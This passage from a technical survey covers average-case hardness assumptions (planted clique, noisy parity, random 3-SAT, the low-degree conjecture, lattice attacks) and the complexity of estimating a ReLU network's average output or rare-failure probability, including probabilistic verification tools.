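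We could remove this bias by keeping only clauses with an odd number of true literals. Single literals and pairs of literals then look perfectly random, but each clause becomes a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination solves the system.

In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed that one-way functions exist if and only if a certain natural problem is mildly hard on average. The problem is to compute Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the n-bit string x within t(n) steps, where t is a fixed polynomial that is at least, for example, 1.1n. Mildly hard on average means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomized algorithm fails to compute Kᵗ(x) on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings, for all large enough n.

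To get a one-way function from this hardness, let f take a random length ℓ ≤ n + c and n + c random bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps and outputs ℓ and the program's output. The constant c is large enough that every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits. Given an algorithm that inverts f, we can compute Kᵗ(x) by trying to invert f on (ℓ, x) for each ℓ and taking the smallest ℓ that works.

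This succeeds on most strings because of domination. The function f outputs the pair (Kᵗ(x), x) with probability at least 2^(−(n+c))/(n + c), and x has probability 2⁻ⁿ under the uniform distribution. An inverter with failure rate δ therefore gives the wrong Kᵗ(x) on at most a 2^c·(n + c)·δ fraction of strings. So if Kᵗ is mildly hard, every efficient inverter fails on a noticeable fraction of f's outputs. A standard construction then evaluates f on many independent inputs, so that efficient inverters almost always fail.

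For the converse, Liu and Pass used a one-way function to generate strings that have short programs but look random to efficient algorithms. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ on nearly all strings could tell the generated strings from random ones, unless it failed on all the generated ones. Liu and Pass ruled this out by making the generated strings too varied to all fit in the small set on which the algorithm fails.

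### Planted clique

We plant a clique in a random graph with n vertices and edge probability 1/2 by choosing k vertices at random and joining every pair of them. The task is to find these vertices. When n is a million, the largest clique in the graph before planting almost certainly has 33 vertices. The estimate 2 log₂ n gives about 40, and lower-order terms account for the difference. Once k is well above 2 log₂ n, the planted clique is almost certainly the only one of its size, and an exhaustive search over small sets of vertices finds it in time n^(O(log n)).

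The known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be of order √n, which is 1,000 in this example. The simplest one counts each vertex's neighbours. An ordinary vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500, and belonging to the clique adds about k/2. If k = 20,000, the clique's vertices are about 20 standard deviations above average and easy to spot. If k = 1,000, they are only about one standard deviation above average, and about 160,000 other vertices are at least that far above it.

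In 1998 Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov showed how to find cliques of size c√n, for any constant c > 0, from an eigenvector of the graph's adjacency matrix. For small c, their method first guesses a few clique vertices and keeps only their common neighbours. Guessing ten vertices correctly divides the number of vertices outside the clique by about 1,000 but removes only ten from the clique, so the ratio of the clique's size to the square root of the number of vertices rises by a factor of about 32. There are at most n¹⁰ sets of ten vertices to try, so the running time stays polynomial. For cliques of size n^0.49, the number of guessed vertices must grow with log n, and the running time is no longer polynomial.

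Whoever generates a planted clique instance knows where the clique is, so the problem's hardness would imply that one-way functions exist. Nobody has reduced a worst-case problem to planted clique, so the main evidence for its hardness is failed attempts to solve it efficiently and lower bounds for restricted methods. For example, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that polynomial-size relaxations in the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of convex optimization methods, cannot detect planted cliques much smaller than √n in an n-vertex graph.

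### Learning parity with noise

Learning parity with noise is learning with errors with modulus 2. The solver must find a secret list s of n bits from many samples (a, b), where a is uniformly random and b = a·s + e modulo 2. The error e is 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise.

The errors defeat Gaussian elimination because it adds samples together. The sum of j samples has a wrong label with probability

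(1 − (1 − 2η)^j)/2.

With η = 1/8 this is 22% for two samples, and for 50 samples it differs from 1/2 by less than one part in a million. A solver could instead draw batches of n samples until one has no errors. This is feasible for n = 100, where about one batch in 630,000 is error-free, but for n = 1,000 the rate is about one in 10⁵⁸.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method. It collects a huge number of samples, sorts them by one block of bits, and adds pairs that agree on that block, which sets the block to zero. Repeating this for about ½ log₂ n blocks isolates a few bits of the secret after adding only about √n samples, so the sums still carry some information about those bits despite the errors. For constant η the method takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and no known algorithm improves on the form of this bound.

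If learning parity with noise is hard at a constant noise rate η, we are at least in Minicrypt. In 2003 Michael Alekhnovich built public-key encryption from a version with η near 1/√n, so if that version is hard, we are in Cryptomania. It is easier to solve than the constant-noise version, since n samples are all free of errors with probability about e^(−√n). In 2019 Zvika Brakerski and colleagues found a reduction from the worst case, but it starts from a decoding problem with very few errors and ends at error rates extremely close to 1/2. Worst-case reductions give much better support for the hardness of learning with errors when the modulus is large.

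### Refuting random 3-SAT

A random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)^m satisfying assignments on average. This average is below 1 when m exceeds about 5.2n, but nearly all formulas are already unsatisfiable once m exceeds about 4.27n. Above this threshold, a heuristic that always answers "unsatisfiable" is nearly always right, so the interesting task is errorless refutation. A refutation algorithm must answer "unsatisfiable" for most random formulas and never for a satisfiable one.

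Proving that a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses is unsatisfiable is easy when m is large enough. Each variable occurs in about 3m/n clauses. Setting one variable to true makes its literal false in about half of its clauses, which leaves about 1.5m/n random clauses with two variables each. More than n such clauses are almost certainly contradictory, and an efficient 2-SAT algorithm can confirm this. If setting the variable to false also gives a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable. The method works when m is above about (2/3)n², or 67 million clauses when n = 10,000.

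Methods based on eigenvalues reduce the requirement to about n^1.5 clauses, or a million in this example. Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek proved in 2006 that short proofs of unsatisfiability exist at about n^1.4 clauses, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. Feige had earlier hypothesized that no efficient algorithm refutes random formulas with a constant number of clauses per variable, however large the constant, and used this hypothesis to derive the hardness of several approximation problems. These formulas contain no planted solution, so the hypothesis does not directly give one-way functions.

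Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution, the proof system behind most practical solvers, needs 2^(cn) steps to refute such formulas, where c > 0 depends on the number of clauses per variable. The algorithms that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 take only 2^(o(n)) steps on every formula, including these, so the lower bound for resolution does not hold for algorithms in general. The new running time is still far from polynomial and does not contradict Feige's hypothesis.

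### The low-degree method

A more flexible approach to restricted lower bounds considers every test that is a polynomial of low degree in the input. Let Q be the distribution without a planted structure and P the distribution with one. The degree-D advantage is

Adv(D) = max |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| / √(Var_Q[f]),

where the maximum runs over polynomials f of degree at most D. It measures how far a test's mean can shift compared with its ordinary fluctuations.

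For planted clique, the simplest test of degree 1 counts edges. In an ordinary random graph on n vertices, the count has a standard deviation of about n/(2√2). Planting a clique of k vertices adds about k²/4 edges, so the advantage, which is the ratio of the two, is about k²/(√2·n). With n a million, this is 0.7 for k = 1,000 and 0.007 for k = 100. The advantage therefore becomes small as k falls below about √n, which is also where the known algorithms stop working.

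Higher degrees give the same threshold. If each edge is written as 1 and each missing edge as −1, the product of the entries for a set of vertex pairs touching v vertices has mean 0 under Q and about (k/n)^v under P. The squared advantage is the sum of the squares of these means under P. Since v vertices can be chosen in at most n^v ways, each pattern on v vertices contributes at most (k²/n)^v. If k = n^(1/2−ε), this bound is n^(−2εv), and the total stays bounded for degrees somewhat above log n. Such degrees matter because polynomials of degree about log n can approximate many algorithms based on eigenvalues.

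These calculations prove only that low-degree tests fail. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that, under suitable conditions, all efficient tests then fail too. The conditions are necessary because tests up to a degree proportional to n have zero advantage on random linear equations modulo 2 with a planted solution, yet Gaussian elimination recognizes such equations. Hopkins therefore required that the test still work after random bits replace a constant fraction of the input, which defeats Gaussian elimination. He also required that Q be uniform and that relabelling the vertices leave P unchanged, which makes it harder to hide a code in known positions.

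Many researchers used a stronger form of the conjecture, in which bounded advantage up to degree D rules out every algorithm that takes fewer than n^D steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted it in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. For graphs, their planted distribution has zero advantage up to degree n^(1−O(ε)), where ε is the fraction of edges replaced, so the conjecture predicts a nearly exponential running time, but their algorithm takes only n^(O(log n)) steps.

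The construction hides the values of a random polynomial over a finite field. The edges from a vertex to about log n special vertices encode a point and the polynomial's value there. Any small set of values looks perfectly random. Replacing a constant fraction of the edges damages most of the encoded values, but a decoding algorithm can recover the polynomial from the few that are left intact. The algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps because it must first try every possible choice of the special vertices.

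This left open the most important version, in which bounded advantage up to degree (log n)^(1+c), for some c > 0, rules out polynomial-time tests. Mao refuted that version in July 2026 in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, with help from OpenAI's models. In his construction, each vertex has a hidden vector, and two vertices are joined if a random bilinear function of their vectors equals 1 modulo 2. Any small set of these vectors is linearly independent, so any small set of edges is uniformly random.

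The test picks on the order of log n vertices as anchors, without searching for the special vertices. For each of √n other vertices, it records the edges to the anchors. It then expands each record into a longer column containing the products of up to s of its bits, for a suitable s, and checks whether the columns are linearly dependent modulo 2. In an ordinary random graph, they are almost certainly independent. In a planted graph, more than n^(1/4) columns remain undamaged if the fraction of replaced edges is small enough. These columns all lie in a space of dimension less than n^(1/4), so they must be dependent.

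Neither counterexample provides a faster algorithm for planted clique, where the low-degree prediction still matches the best known methods. A separate group including Hsieh proved that the conjecture holds for strings whose distribution is unaffected by any reordering of their bits. For graphs, Mao concludes that a correct general conjecture must exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but he leaves open how to define that structure. His planted distribution is also not known to be samplable, because the sampler needs a suitable stored string for each n, so the polynomial-time conjecture might still hold for samplable distributions. Until someone finds the right condition, a bounded advantage is evidence of hardness only for problems without such structure, and researchers have to judge case by case whether a problem has it.

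### Reductions between average-case problems

A reduction from one distributional problem to another shows that if the first is hard, so is the second, without restricting the kind of algorithm considered. For example, assuming planted clique is hard, researchers have shown that it is also hard to find a sparse direction along which high-dimensional data vary unusually much. Each such problem gives algorithm designers another way to refute the original assumption, so their failure to do so is stronger evidence for it. However, a good algorithm for planted clique would remove the support that these reductions give to the hardness of all the other problems.

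Such reductions are scarce because they must produce the right distribution. Buhai and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to reduce refuting random 4-SAT to refuting random 3-SAT, even when both formulas have many more clauses than variables. The standard worst-case reduction replaces each clause (a OR b OR c OR d) with (a OR b OR z) AND (NOT z OR c OR d), using a new variable z for each clause. But each new variable occurs exactly twice, once with each sign. This almost never happens for so many variables in a dense random 3-SAT formula, so a heuristic for random formulas is not guaranteed to work on the result.

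### The assumptions in December 2026

In August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s inspired the quantum factoring algorithm, seriously challenged the lattice assumptions by claiming an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. The problem is to find a secret number d from samples, each consisting of a random label y between 0 and N − 1, where N = 2ⁿ, and a quantum bit whose phase is proportional to d·y. Oded Regev had proved that an efficient algorithm for this problem would yield one for a lattice problem. He had also outlined an approach to the dihedral coset problem that requires solving random subset-sum problems, a requirement Simon claimed to have removed.

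Within days Daniel Apon found a false lemma in the proof. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms*, then showed that the algorithm itself cannot work. In Regev's approach, the last bit of d affects only the interference between sets of labels whose sums differ by exactly N/2. Checking an exact sum requires the low-order bits of the labels. If an algorithm with m samples keeps only one of K possible summaries of each label, it can distinguish odd from even d with an advantage of at most

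m√(K/N).

Simon's algorithm effectively uses only the top third of each label's bits, so K is 2^(n/3) and the advantage is at most about m·2^(−n/3). Simon responded in October that the analysis mishandles the algorithm's selection of favourable measurement outcomes. Fernandez (2026), in *Beyond LWE*, replies that selecting outcomes that occur with noticeable probability can increase an exponentially small advantage by only a polynomial factor.

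As Fernandez also notes, one algorithm's failure does not show that the problem is hard. The theorem of Gupte and colleagues is more informative than an error report because it rules out every algorithm that follows Regev's approach and discards that much of the labels. The best known attacks on lattices still take exponential time, about 2^(0.292d) steps in dimension d on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.257d) on a quantum one.

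Other cryptographic assumptions have failed after years of scrutiny. Fernandez lists two candidates for standardization that researchers broke with ordinary computers in 2022. They found a polynomial-time attack on SIKE, and a laptop could break the smallest version of Rainbow in about 53 hours. Since 2024 researchers have also found weaknesses in the 1978 McEliece system, and Germany's information security agency now advises against new deployments. These attacks exploit the special structure that lets the legitimate user decrypt. Parity with noise uses random codes that lack this structure, so the attacks do not apply to it.

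Researchers now use AI systems both in attacks and in evaluating them. In July, a search with Claude that cost Anthropic $100,000 found cryptographic weaknesses, according to Willison (2026). Gupte and colleagues found the general form of their theorem in conversation with an OpenAI model, which also helped them write a computer-checked proof.

A thousand failed attacks by copies of one model are weaker evidence that a problem is hard than a thousand failures by researchers who think differently from one another. The security consultant Ivezic (2026) makes a similar point about successful attacks in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*. He argues that two people who check a claimed attack with one model may share its blind spots, and describes two groups that used the same model in very different ways and posted essentially the same proof within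 four hours of each other.

OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 largely do not address the problems in this section. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 headings in theoretical computer science, and none mentions planted clique, parity with noise or the refutation of random formulas. The closest result is an algorithm that solves every subset-sum instance with n numbers in time O(2^(0.49n)), slightly below the old bound of about 2^(n/2). For random instances, which matter for cryptography, researchers already had methods that take about 2^(0.29n) steps. Another manuscript, listed under probability, concerns the density at which random formulas become unsatisfiable, not how to prove that a given formula is unsatisfiable.

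The lack of a reported result on planted clique is weak evidence that the problem is hard. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, and that the company released statistics on the number of problems attempted. That number does not show whether the model spent any time on planted clique.

There may also be unpublished results. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about such results in late November, including about P versus NP. A proof that P ≠ NP would not endanger any encryption, but an efficient algorithm for learning with errors, which could exist even if P ≠ NP, would endanger a great deal of it.

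## How hard it is to estimate a network's average output

The difficulty of estimating how a fixed network M behaves on random inputs depends on the accuracy required. Suppose that M's output lies between 0 and 1, that x comes from a samplable distribution, and that p is the probability of some output we want to avoid, such as M(x) > t. There are four tasks to keep apart:

- exact mean: compute E[M(x)];
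- additive error: find a number within ε of E[M(x)];
- relative error: find a number between (1 − r)p and (1 + r)p;
- existence: decide whether any input at all produces the bad output.

If p is one in a million, an estimate of zero has an additive error of only one in a million but a relative error of 100%. It also suggests the wrong answer to the existence question.

### Logic gates made of ReLU units

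When its inputs are 0 or 1, a ReLU unit can act as a logic gate:

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1), NOT a = 1 − a, a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

A ReLU unit can compute the AND of two bits a and b as ReLU(a + b − 1). The sum a + b − 1 is 1 if both bits are 1. Otherwise it is 0 or −1, and ReLU returns 0. Negation requires no extra unit, because the next layer's weights and biases can replace a with 1 − a. Any Boolean circuit can therefore be written as a ReLU network with one unit for each AND or OR gate, plus units that carry values unchanged to later layers.

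Formulas need only two hidden layers. For (x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR x₄), the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) and u₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₄).

Each of u₁ and u₂ is 1 when its clause is false and 0 otherwise. The output M(x) = ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂) is 1 on the 12 satisfying assignments and 0 on the other four, so its mean over random bits is 3/4. For a formula with n variables, the number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ·E[M(x)]. Computing the exact mean is therefore #P-hard. Estimating it with an additive error below 2^(−n−1) is also #P-hard, because multiplying the estimate by 2ⁿ and rounding would give the exact count. Marzari and colleagues used a similar reduction in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) to prove that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete.

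Gaussian inputs do not make the exact mean easier to compute. Two more units can turn a Gaussian coordinate z into a bit, using ReLU(Kz) − ReLU(Kz − 1). This is 0 for negative z, 1 for z above 1/K, and strictly between 0 and 1 with probability at most 0.4/K. If K = n·2ⁿ, the probability that any of the n bits is not exactly 0 or 1 is at most 0.4·2⁻ⁿ. The mean therefore changes by less than half of 2⁻ⁿ, and rounding still gives the count. Writing down this K takes only about n + log₂ n bits.

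### Whether a bad output exists

The network built from a formula outputs 1 on some assignment exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the existence task is NP-hard. The task is also in NP, because a list of the units that are active on a bad input serves as a short proof. With that list fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check whether some bad input activates exactly those units.

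Real-valued inputs require a more careful construction. If every input is 1/2, the three literals in each clause add up to 3/2, so every clause unit returns 0 and the network outputs 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) avoids this by passing each literal through a ramp that is 0 up to 1/2 and reaches 1 just before 1. Rounding the coordinates of any point in the cube [0,1]ⁿ to the nearest bit gives an assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment makes some clause false, so all of that clause's literals are at most 1/2 at the original point. The ramp maps them to 0, so the network outputs 0 everywhere in the cube. If the formula is satisfiable, the network outputs 1 on a small cube around each satisfying assignment.

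Very small networks are already hard. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, use one hidden layer with three units to encode the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two parts with equal sums. Let W be the total, which we can assume is even, and let S be the sum of the numbers that the input bits select. With an extra input bit x₀, the network computes, up to scaling,

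x₀ − |S − x₀W/2|.

Two ReLU units give the absolute value. The output is positive only if x₀ = 1 and S is exactly half of W.

Limiting the number of inputs does not help either if the network can be deep. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that existence is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer. The input's base-4 digits encode an assignment, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and successive layers read the digits in order. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between valid encodings. The network computes a continuous function, so it needs these gaps to switch from one digit's value to the other's. With one unit per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. With two or three, its complexity on the whole interval is open.

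### What sampling costs

Estimating the average to within an additive error is far easier. If a network's output always lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the mean of N independent runs differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). About 26,500 runs are therefore enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. The number of runs needed grows like 1/ε² and does not depend on the weights, the depth or the number of inputs.

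For relative error, what matters is how often the bad output turns up. In N runs it occurs about pN times, with a standard deviation of about √(pN). To bring the standard deviation down to a fraction r of the expected number, we need

N ≈ 1/(r²p).

Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% of its value takes about 100 million runs, which produce about 100 occurrences, give or take 10. Showing that an output is rare takes fewer runs than measuring how rare it is. If the output never occurs in three million runs, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below one in a million.

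No efficient algorithm can guarantee a small relative error for every network unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms. An estimate with relative error below 1 is zero exactly when the true mean is zero, so it would decide satisfiability. Estimating the mean this way is still probably easier than computing it exactly. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a randomized algorithm with access to a satisfiability solver can approximate counts. The algorithm adds random parity conditions on the input bits, each removing about half of the bad inputs. If there are 2⁴⁰ bad inputs, almost always some survive 35 conditions and none survive 45, so the solver's answers locate the count to within a factor of about 32. To reduce the error, the algorithm can count lists of 100 bad inputs instead. The number of such lists is the 100th power of the original count, so taking the 100th root turns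 the factor of 32 into an error of about 3.5%.

| Task | Efficient algorithm for every network? | Random runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mean | Not unless #P problems are easy | No number suffices in general |
| Mean within ε | Yes, if 1/ε is at most polynomial | About 1/ε² |
| Probability within relative error r | Not unless NP problems are easy | About 1/(r²p) |
| Existence of a bad output | Not unless P = NP | About 1/p to find an example |

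### Whether reading the weights can help

Sampling doesn't use the network's weights, so an algorithm that does might need fewer steps. Eric Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls these two approaches inductive and deductive estimation, and applies them to a circuit's acceptance probability, the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1. For example, a deductive estimator might detect that one variable appears without negation in every clause of a formula, and base its estimate on formulas with that structure. Neyman suggests that such methods could be most useful where sampling fails, such as when the acceptance probability is small and the relative error must be small too.

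Feischl and colleagues argued that no algorithm that reads the weights can beat the rate of sampling on every network. After N runs, sampling has an error of about N^(−1/2) times the network's root-mean-square output. Suppose an algorithm could reduce the error to N^(−β) times the root-mean-square output in N steps, with β > 1/2. If a network outputs 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is p and its root-mean-square output is √p. The algorithm could then distinguish this network from one that always outputs 0 once N^β exceeded about 2/√p. For p near 2⁻ⁿ, this takes about 2^(n/(2β)) steps, fewer than the 2ⁿ of exhaustive search.

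The argument assumed the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm for satisfiability does much better than exhaustive search as clauses get longer. The satisfiability algorithms of October 2026 refuted this hypothesis and the weaker one it implies. The bound of Feischl and colleagues therefore no longer has support, although it may still be true. One could rebuild the argument with deeper networks that encode circuits of, say, n² gates on n inputs, for which the new algorithms are slower than exhaustive search. The lower bound would then depend on the assumption that exhaustive search is nearly optimal for these circuits.

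The difficulty also depends on depth. Feischl and colleagues give fast integration algorithms for networks with one hidden layer. These hardness results all concern the worst-case network, so they don't rule out methods that beat sampling on most networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives such methods, based on cumulants.

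### Estimating without random numbers

Sampling also gives a different estimate each time. Rounding does not always remove the differences. If the true value is 0.25 and we round to one decimal place, estimates of 0.249 and 0.251 become 0.2 and 0.3. In *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism*, Dixon, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2021) related this variation to promise problems, which require correct answers only on inputs that meet some condition, such as circuits with an acceptance probability of at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. They proved that an efficient randomized algorithm can return the same additive estimate nearly every time if and only if every promise problem with an efficient randomized algorithm agrees, wherever its promise holds, with some problem in BPP.

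An efficient deterministic algorithm for estimating a network's average output would prove that P = BPP. Fixing the input to a BPP algorithm leaves a circuit whose inputs are the coin flips. This circuit accepts with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, and estimating that probability with an additive error below 1/6 shows which.

Most theorists expect a fast deterministic estimator to exist, but proving that one works seems to require progress on circuit lower bounds. Ryan Williams showed in *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* (2012) that even a slow one would imply such bounds. It would only need to estimate acceptance probabilities to within 1/6 in 2ⁿ/n¹⁰ steps, which is n¹⁰ times faster than trying every input, for circuits somewhat larger than polynomial size. Some problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time would then provably need large circuits.

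### How average-case hardness could replace random samples

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that every circuit up to a given size accepts with nearly the same probability as a truly random string. We can therefore estimate a circuit's acceptance probability without randomness by running it on the generator's output for every possible seed and averaging the results. With 20-bit seeds, this takes 1,048,576 runs. If the seed length is proportional to log n, the number of runs is polynomial in n.

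In 1982 Andrew Yao built pseudorandom generators from one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that map the set of n-bit strings one to one onto itself. Cryptographic generators must be secure against attackers who compute for longer than the generator does. But a generator used to estimate probabilities may run for longer than the circuit it has to fool. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson used this fact to build generators that needed only a function computable in exponential time and hard on average. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, Nisan and Wigderson's work made the connection between average-case complexity and the removal of randomness simpler and more general.

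The generator applies f to many overlapping parts of the seed. For example, a 49-bit seed can fill a 7-by-7 grid. Each polynomial q of degree at most 2 modulo 7 selects a set of seven cells (a, q(a)), one in each column. There are 343 such polynomials, and two different ones agree in at most two places, so any two sets share at most two cells. Applying f to the seven bits in each set turns 49 bits into 343.

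Suppose a circuit's probability of accepting these outputs differs by ε from its probability of accepting random strings. If we replace the 343 output bits with random ones, one at a time, at least one replacement must change the acceptance probability by ε/343 or more. Yao showed how to turn the circuit into a predictor that guesses that bit from the bits before it, with an advantage of ε/343 over chance. We then fix all the seed bits outside the set that determines the predicted bit, at the values for which the predictor does best. Each earlier output bit then depends on at most two unfixed bits, so a four-entry table can supply it. Together, the circuit and these small tables predict f on a random input better than chance, which contradicts the assumption that f is hard on average.

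To get seeds of length proportional to log n, the theorem requires a function on m bits that can be computed in time 2^(O(m)) but that no circuit of size 2^(cm), for some constant c > 0, can predict noticeably better than chance. Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved in 1997 that worst-case hardness is enough, so P = BPP if some function computable in time 2^(O(m)) requires circuits of size 2^(cm). Their proof uses low-degree polynomials to turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness for exponential-time problems, then applies a version of the XOR lemma that uses few random bits.

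The average in this assumption is over the inputs to f. The resulting estimate holds for every circuit of the given size, and so for every network such a circuit can simulate, without requiring a distribution over networks. But the error is additive. With 2²⁰ seeds, every estimate is a multiple of about one in a million, which is too coarse to measure a probability of one in a billion.

A generator also treats the network as a black box, while a white-box method would estimate the acceptance probability by examining the circuit itself. In *Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (2016), Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam proved that the two approaches are equally powerful in one average-case setting. In that setting, the deterministic algorithm may take subexponential time and must succeed for infinitely many input lengths on most instances from any samplable distribution.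 The instances in the white-box version are circuits, so this distribution corresponds to one over networks.

### Testing a network by reading a few weights

Czumaj and Sohler found a case in which a few weights reveal something that random runs would almost never show. Their basic model is a network with n input bits, one hidden layer of m ReLU units and no biases. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and the answer is 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise. A tester can look up individual weights and must distinguish two cases:

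- the network answers 0 on every input;
- the network is (ε, δ)-far from doing so, meaning that even after changes to an ε fraction of the weights in each layer, it still answers 1 on more than a δ fraction of uniformly random inputs.

The tester may give either verdict on networks that fit neither description, which is how it avoids the NP-hardness of the exact question. It randomly samples input and hidden units, reads the weights between them, adds a suitable bias to the output of this small network, and checks every possible input to it. If a network is far from zero, its output on some input is at least proportional to εnm, and a random sample of its units preserves a scaled version of that output. For a fixed error probability, the tester reads about ε⁻⁶ weights, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the network's size. It works for δ as small as e^(−n/16).

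Random runs can miss such a network. Suppose it has 300,000 input bits, with 10,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B. Each 1 in A adds 10,000 to the output, each 1 in B subtracts 20,000, and the other bits have no effect. The answer is 1 only if A contains more than twice as many ones as B. A random input has about 5,000 ones in A and 10,000 in B, so this happens with probability below e^(−1250). Sampling would take exponentially many runs to find an input that gives 1, but the tester rejects the network because it is far from zero for ε = 1/90,000.

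The separation is only of theoretical interest, at least with these constants. Czumaj and Sohler prove it for ε below 2⁻¹⁶, where ε⁻⁶ exceeds 10²⁸, more than the number of weights in any existing network. The tester's running time can also be exponential in the number of inputs it samples. Being far from zero is also a coarse property, because they prove that every network in this model is close either to the function that always outputs 0 or to the one that outputs 1 whenever some input bit is 1. With 10,000 input bits, changing about 5% of the weights can make any network match one of these two functions on 99% of inputs. The test therefore gives no estimate of how often the unmodified network outputs 1.

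They extended the tester to any constant number of hidden layers, but it relies on the inputs being uniformly distributed. For an arbitrary distribution, which the tester can only sample, they proved that the number of queries must grow almost linearly with n. In the simplest version of the proof, the inputs form secret pairs with identical weights to half of the hidden units, and the distribution switches on one pair at a time. A tester cannot detect the pairing until it queries both members of a pair, which takes about √n queries.

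### Probabilistic verification in practice

Probabilistic verification tools compute lower and upper bounds on p for a particular trained network. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) distinguishes sound methods, whose bounds are certain, from probably sound ones, whose bounds hold with a stated confidence. The paper's tool, PV, is sound. It divides the input space into boxes, bounds the network's output on each box, and splits any box whose bounds are inconclusive.

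For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability of the bad event ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) > 1/2. Over the whole square the output ranges from 0 to 1, so this range gives no useful bound on p. If we cut the square into quarters, the event is impossible in three of them, so p is at most 1/4. We then cut the remaining quarter into four boxes. The event occurs everywhere in one box except at a single corner, never occurs in another, and is undecided in the other two. Each box has probability 1/16, so p lies between 1/16 and 3/16. The true value is 1/8.

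The undecided boxes lie along the boundary of the event, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so most tests have used small networks. A standard benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. PV solved one set of problems on these networks in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound tool.

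*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to guess where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies, then chooses boxes that fit it. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, its intervals for the probability of safe behaviour were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes to compute. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units, the intervals were 8 to 65 points wide. Random sampling alone is much faster on an ACAS Xu network, which has only about 13,000 weights. The 26,500 runs needed to estimate the probability to within one point with 99% confidence take well under a second. The slower method's interval is certain to contain the true probability, but it is usually wider.

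Splitting on hidden units works better when there are many inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits a problem by whether the input to a chosen ReLU unit is negative, which makes that unit linear in each part. Wang and Tsiotras used it to check whether image classifiers keep their answer with probability at least 95% when small Gaussian noise is added to the image. For their largest handwritten-digit network, with 784 inputs, ten hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 10 million weights, the better of the method's two versions settled 57% of cases within two minutes, compared with 7% for PV. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, PV did better, settling 92% of cases compared with 48% for BaB-prob.

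Their method is sound in theory, but in these experiments they estimated the probability of each part by sampling, so the results hold with nearly always above 99.99% confidence. Sampling the whole network can give the same confidence. For example, if the network keeps its answer on 99% of about 2,900 noisy images, the true probability that it keeps its answer is at least 95%, with that confidence.

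## Learning a network's function from examples

An estimate of E[M(x)] is a single number. A more ambitious goal is to predict M(x) on new inputs, given only examples of the network's inputs and outputs. Many of the best-known hardness results about neural networks concern this learning problem, and readers can easily mistake them for results about estimating averages.

### Learning under a known distribution

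Fix a class of networks, such as those with d inputs, one hidden layer and at most k hidden units, and a distribution D over inputs. The learner receives pairs (x, f(x)), where f is an unknown network in the class and each x is an independent draw from D. It must output a function h, called a hypothesis, that with probability at least 2/3 satisfies

E[(h(x) − f(x))²] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

An efficient learner takes time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the size of the network. In most of the results below, D is the standard Gaussian distribution and the learner knows this. The hypothesis doesn't have to be a network in the class, or a network at all. Polynomially many examples contain enough information to find a good hypothesis, so the difficulty is in computing one.

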